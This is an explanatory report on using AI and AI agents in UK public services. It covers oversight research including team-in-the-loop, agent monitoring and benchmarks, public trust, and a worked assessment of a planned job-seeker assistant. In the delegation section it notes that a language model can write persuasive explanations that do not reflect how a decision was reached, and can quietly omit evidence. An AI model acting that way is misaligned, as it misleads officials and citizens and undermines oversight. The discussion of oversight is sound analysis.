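Old computer systems are another obstacle. In March 2025, 21 of the 72 highest-risk systems that the government had prioritised still had no funding for repairs, according to the committee's MPs, quoted in The Stack's *UK gov’s AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. An AI tool that reads an application in seconds won't speed up the service much if an official must still copy the result into a database by hand.

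*Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the government expects to save £45 billion a year through digital technology and AI. The 2024 estimate gives little support to a figure that large. The National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key* puts public-sector staff costs at £260 billion for 6.2 million people, or about £42,000 each. At that rate, the estimate's 1,200 working years are worth about £50 million, roughly 0.1% of £45 billion. Saving ten minutes per transaction instead of one would raise that to about 1%. The £45 billion covers far more than these 201 services, so the comparison doesn't show that the target is wrong, but most of the savings would have to come from elsewhere. As of July 2026, the National Audit Office still described the efficiency benefits of AI and digital technology as "expected".

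## What does this work say about AI agents and who should oversee them?

Straub and his colleagues wrote about autonomy before language-model agents were widely used, and none of their government papers is devoted to such agents. The last of those papers appeared in March 2024. That autumn, according to *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025), major AI companies began releasing agents that can operate a computer. The most useful idea for agents from Straub's group is that an organisation should be responsible for overseeing a high-stakes system, because one reviewer can't do it alone. The group developed this idea by looking at hospital doctors, and other researchers have since taken up the harder case of systems that act over many steps.

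### Autonomy and self-modification

In the 2023 journal paper, Straub and colleagues distinguish AI systems by how autonomous they are and whether they can modify themselves. Autonomy brings moral dilemmas, such as whether a self-driving car should hit pedestrians or sacrifice its passenger. If a machine can change its own underlying design without new training data or a programmer's instructions, people may have to reverse-engineer it to explain what it did, and the supplier's terms of service may forbid that. The group suggests that such self-modifying machines are arguably a separate class of risk.

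Most of today's agents don't fit that description, because the model inside an agent usually stays fixed while the agent works. The agent's behaviour varies with its instructions, its stored notes and the tools it can use. But a public body that buys a general-purpose model still can't fully inspect how the supplier trained it, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out in their typology. A department may therefore be unable to explain an agent's behaviour even if the agent has never rewritten itself.

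The group singles out autonomy, but none of the framework's three dimensions measures it. A program that recommends refusing a permit could therefore occupy the same position in the framework as one that issues the refusal. The two would differ on normative divergence only if a standard forbade the automatic refusal or people objected to it.

In their paper, Straub and colleagues say that accountability may be meaningful only when it applies to human operators, since machines arguably can't be legal agents. On this view, if an AI agent wrongly closes a benefit claim, an official has to answer for it. They also say governments must continuously assess their systems, because these can change over time, but they don't say who should do this or how often.

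### Why one reviewer is not enough

The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", someone who can exercise judgement when an algorithm produces a prediction or decision. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023), which Straub and Bright co-wrote, argues that this person often won't know enough to intervene. For example, a doctor looking at a computer's diagnosis may not know which patients' records the developers used to train the program. The paper also cites evidence that people defer to algorithms and struggle to judge how good the algorithms are.

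In many public services, experts already check one another's decisions. The group used a framework by the political economist Elinor Ostrom to work out how AI might affect those checks. Ostrom studied "rules in use", the rules people would cite if a colleague asked them to justify what they had done. These include both laws and unwritten habits.

Morgan and colleagues applied Ostrom's seven types of rule to hospital doctors in England and Wales. They judged five of them most important for oversight:

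| Type of rule | Example among hospital doctors | What AI might change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position: who holds which role | Consultants supervise junior doctors | Data scientists have no settled place in the team |
| Boundary: how people enter, keep and leave a role | Doctors need a licence and years of training | Trainees may get less practice at tasks that AI takes over |
| Aggregation: how the team reaches a final decision | Each admitted patient has a named consultant | Doctors may defer to the system and stop considering alternatives |
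| Information: who tells whom what | Seniors question juniors about their reasoning | A system may be unable to answer questions or show how unsure it is |
| Payoff: rewards and penalties | A serious mistake can harm a doctor's career | Doctors may have less incentive to train a system than a junior colleague |

When a junior doctor proposes a treatment, the consultant can ask what else the doctor considered and why they ruled it out, and the answers reveal any weak points. If the proposal came from a program, the junior doctor may only be able to repeat its output. The group therefore sees a role for data specialists in clinical teams. One obstacle it notes is that the health service puts its digital staff on administrative or clerical pay scales, and few of them hold senior posts.

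This is a good account of what a lone reviewer lacks, but it is based on documents and earlier research. The group didn't interview doctors or observe a hospital using AI, so the table's last column lists possible rather than observed effects. Junior doctors on a team may also be reluctant to contradict a senior one, as the group acknowledges. The paper doesn't estimate how much time team oversight takes, but working together slowed people down in Straub's photo-labelling experiment.

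Shared oversight could also let everyone assume that someone else is checking. In a hospital, the named consultant guards against this, and a benefits office would need an equivalent.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about organisations. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) cites Herrmann and Pfeiffer's case for "keeping the organization in the loop", which they illustrate with software that predicts when machines need maintenance. Staff can reject an AI system's output only if their employer's practices allow it. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) likewise states that oversight is easier for a team than for one person, but adds that control may become harder once a company puts AI into most of its teams.

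### From single decisions to continuous action

Rystrøm and colleagues sort AI systems into five categories: hand-coded systems, "glass-box" systems whose learned rules experts can inspect, "black-box" systems whose rules they can't, general-purpose systems such as language models, and agentic systems. Agents have their own category because they take the initiative instead of only responding to inputs. A consultant can question a diagnosis before treatment starts, but an agent might send letters and update records before its team has met. Officials therefore have to monitor an agent while it runs and be able to intervene, because reviewing its results afterwards may be too late.

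The same researchers examined 91 influential papers on AI in public administration and found that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. Anyone who applies the hospital analysis to AI agents risks the same mistake, because Morgan and colleagues mainly considered tools that help doctors make decisions.

Schmitz and colleagues asked whether public bodies are ready for continuous oversight. They interviewed six German officials, each from a different agency, whom they had recruited through an AI course that Schmitz coordinated. The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, which approve a project when it starts or changes and give it little attention afterwards. Some project teams scaled back their plans before approaching these units. Only one official's organisation had a body with formal authority specifically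 over AI.

This arrangement would work less well for agents because they act too often for a separate unit to approve each step, and they work across departments. The researchers conclude that the departments using agents should do much of the oversight, with central coordination. That is close to team-in-the-loop, but it gives more work to staff outside digital units, who the interviewees said were often very busy and had limited digital skills. Officials who work alongside an agent may also let it influence their judgement, which is one reason the researchers would keep some central oversight.

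Six interviews in one country can't show how common these problems are, and the officials' views on agents were mostly predictions. Like some other papers, this one also cites the Turing group's automation estimate in support of agents.

### Testing agents for government work

A department could reduce its need for oversight by testing an agent thoroughly first, but suitable tests are scarce. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) looked for benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, that a public body could rely on. They wanted each benchmark to use realistic public-sector tasks that depend on one another, like steps in a real process, and to report what the agent costs to run and how fairly it treats different groups.

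They used a language model to classify about 1,300 papers and compared its labels with their own on a sample of 54. No benchmark met all the criteria. Only 20.7% of the papers reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness.

The model labelled 15.2% of papers as relevant to the public sector, while the researchers' own rate was 23.5%, so it may have missed some suitable benchmarks. This probably doesn't change the main result, because a complete benchmark has to report both cost and fairness, and the model found only one paper that did.

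Rystrøm and colleagues cite the Turing group's 2024 paper as an example of dividing government work into tasks. Their insistence on connected steps shows a limit of that method, because the automation index counts tasks separately and so doesn't measure how errors accumulate across a service. If an agent handled a service with seven tasks, about the average, and did each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrected, it would complete the whole service without a mistake only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70).

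### Public trust and the feeling of control

Even an agent that passes every test may leave people feeling that they have lost control. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government: Why People Feel They Lose Control*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) ran a survey experiment with 1,198 people in the UK. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, covering tax, welfare benefits and bail. Officials did the work in some versions and AI did it in others. The AI versions described its advantages, and most also warned that government would come to depend on the AI, that people would struggle to challenge its decisions, or that its workings were opaque.

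Reading only about the benefits of AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Descriptions that included a warning about AI raised the sense of lost control much more, from an average of 4.14 when officials did the work to between 5.36 and 5.43. Trust also fell below its level when officials did the work, and about two-thirds of people wanted the state to use less AI.

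No version warned that officials can also be opaque and hard to challenge, so the experiment can't separate fear of AI from a general dislike of unaccountable government. It does suggest that a department can't rely on efficiency to keep public support once people start thinking about these risks.

### A worked case: an assistant for job seekers

In January 2026, the UK government announced in *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* that it would work with the AI company Anthropic to build an assistant that would give job seekers tailored career advice and help them find work. Using it would be optional. The government expected to begin a pilot later that year, as part of a plan to use AI agents in national services. The assessment below is this report's own application of the three dimensions to the announcement, not a rating by Straub and colleagues.

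The obvious way to judge the assistant's operational fitness is to compare it with the staff and job-search websites that people use now. A fair test would measure whether users find suitable jobs and keep them, because people can enjoy talking to an assistant that doesn't help them. Since the service is optional, keen users may differ from everyone else, as they did in the Copilot trials. To account for this, the government could offer early access at random and compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't. The announcement contains no test results, so the assistant doesn't yet qualify for even a "basic" rating.

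Epistemic alignment is harder to apply to open-ended agents. It is defined by how far all affected parties know a system's behaviour "in every circumstance", and nobody could know this about such an agent. An agent that takes ten steps, with five options at each, can follow 5¹⁰ paths, or almost 10 million, from a single request. Language models' outputs are also partly random, so the same request can produce different answers.

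The 2023 version of the paper no longer requires equal knowledge at the top level, only that each party has the knowledge it needs, so a job seeker wouldn't have to understand the assistant as well as its engineers do. But the definition still includes "every circumstance", and if assessors took that phrase literally, every agent would fail and the dimension couldn't distinguish a well-documented agent from an opaque one.

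A more workable standard would be whether people know the limits of the agent's behaviour. Officials can decide which records the assistant may open and which actions it may take, even though they can't predict every sentence it will write. An assistant with no access to the benefits system can't stop a payment, whatever it writes. Job seekers should know what the assistant records about them, who can read those records, and how to reach a person.

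That last point also affects normative divergence. Career advice is fairly uncontroversial, and people can decline it. Using the assistant's records to decide whether someone was looking hard enough for work, or treating refusal to use it as a lack of effort, would make it much more contentious at a Jobcentre. An assessor would have to check how staff use the assistant, because people may find it hard to refuse in an interview even if it is officially optional.

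Ostrom's rules help identify who should oversee the assistant. Jobcentre staff would see bad advice first, but they would need engineers to trace its cause and a contract that obliges the supplier to answer questions. They would also need time to report problems without missing their own targets. One named official should have the authority to suspend the assistant, because a team that must first agree on who is responsible will act too slowly.

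### How much to delegate

The best argument for delegating to AI agents is that government is hard to deal with. An agent can explain the rules, fill in forms and pass information between departments that don't share a system. People who struggle with paperwork stand to gain most. Waiting for an official can also hurt people, especially those who need money now.

Citizens are already using AI to deal with government. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) cites an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini seek this kind of help. It also presents submission volumes from 2018 to 2025 for 12 services where officials or other credible sources have linked surges to AI, though it doesn't establish that AI caused them. If agents make applying much easier and officials still process everything by hand, queues will grow, which gives governments a reason to use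 agents of their own.

The objections based on rights apply even if agents are fast and accurate. Someone who loses a benefit is owed a reason and a real chance to challenge the decision. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a language model can write a persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how the system reached its decision. And a faster service for thousands of applicants doesn't compensate an applicant whose claim it wrongly rejects.

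Putting an official at the end of the process only partly addresses this. Rystrøm and colleagues observe in their benchmark study that an agent compiling the evidence for a case makes many small choices about what to include. The official may decide freely and still never see a document that would have changed the decision. European data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but Morgan and colleagues note that the word is ambiguous. A department could satisfy the law with an official who approves whatever the agent recommends.

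Defenders of delegation can reply that officials also overlook documents and give poor reasons, and that an agent can log every step. A log does make it easier to find out what went wrong, but someone still has to read it, and it doesn't justify the decision to the person affected.

Departments should delegate most freely to AI agents where the citizen can check the result and undo it. For example, a job seeker can delete a bad draft of an application. But someone whose benefits stop may be unable to pay the rent during an appeal, so officials who have seen the evidence should decide whether to stop benefits before any payment is cut off.
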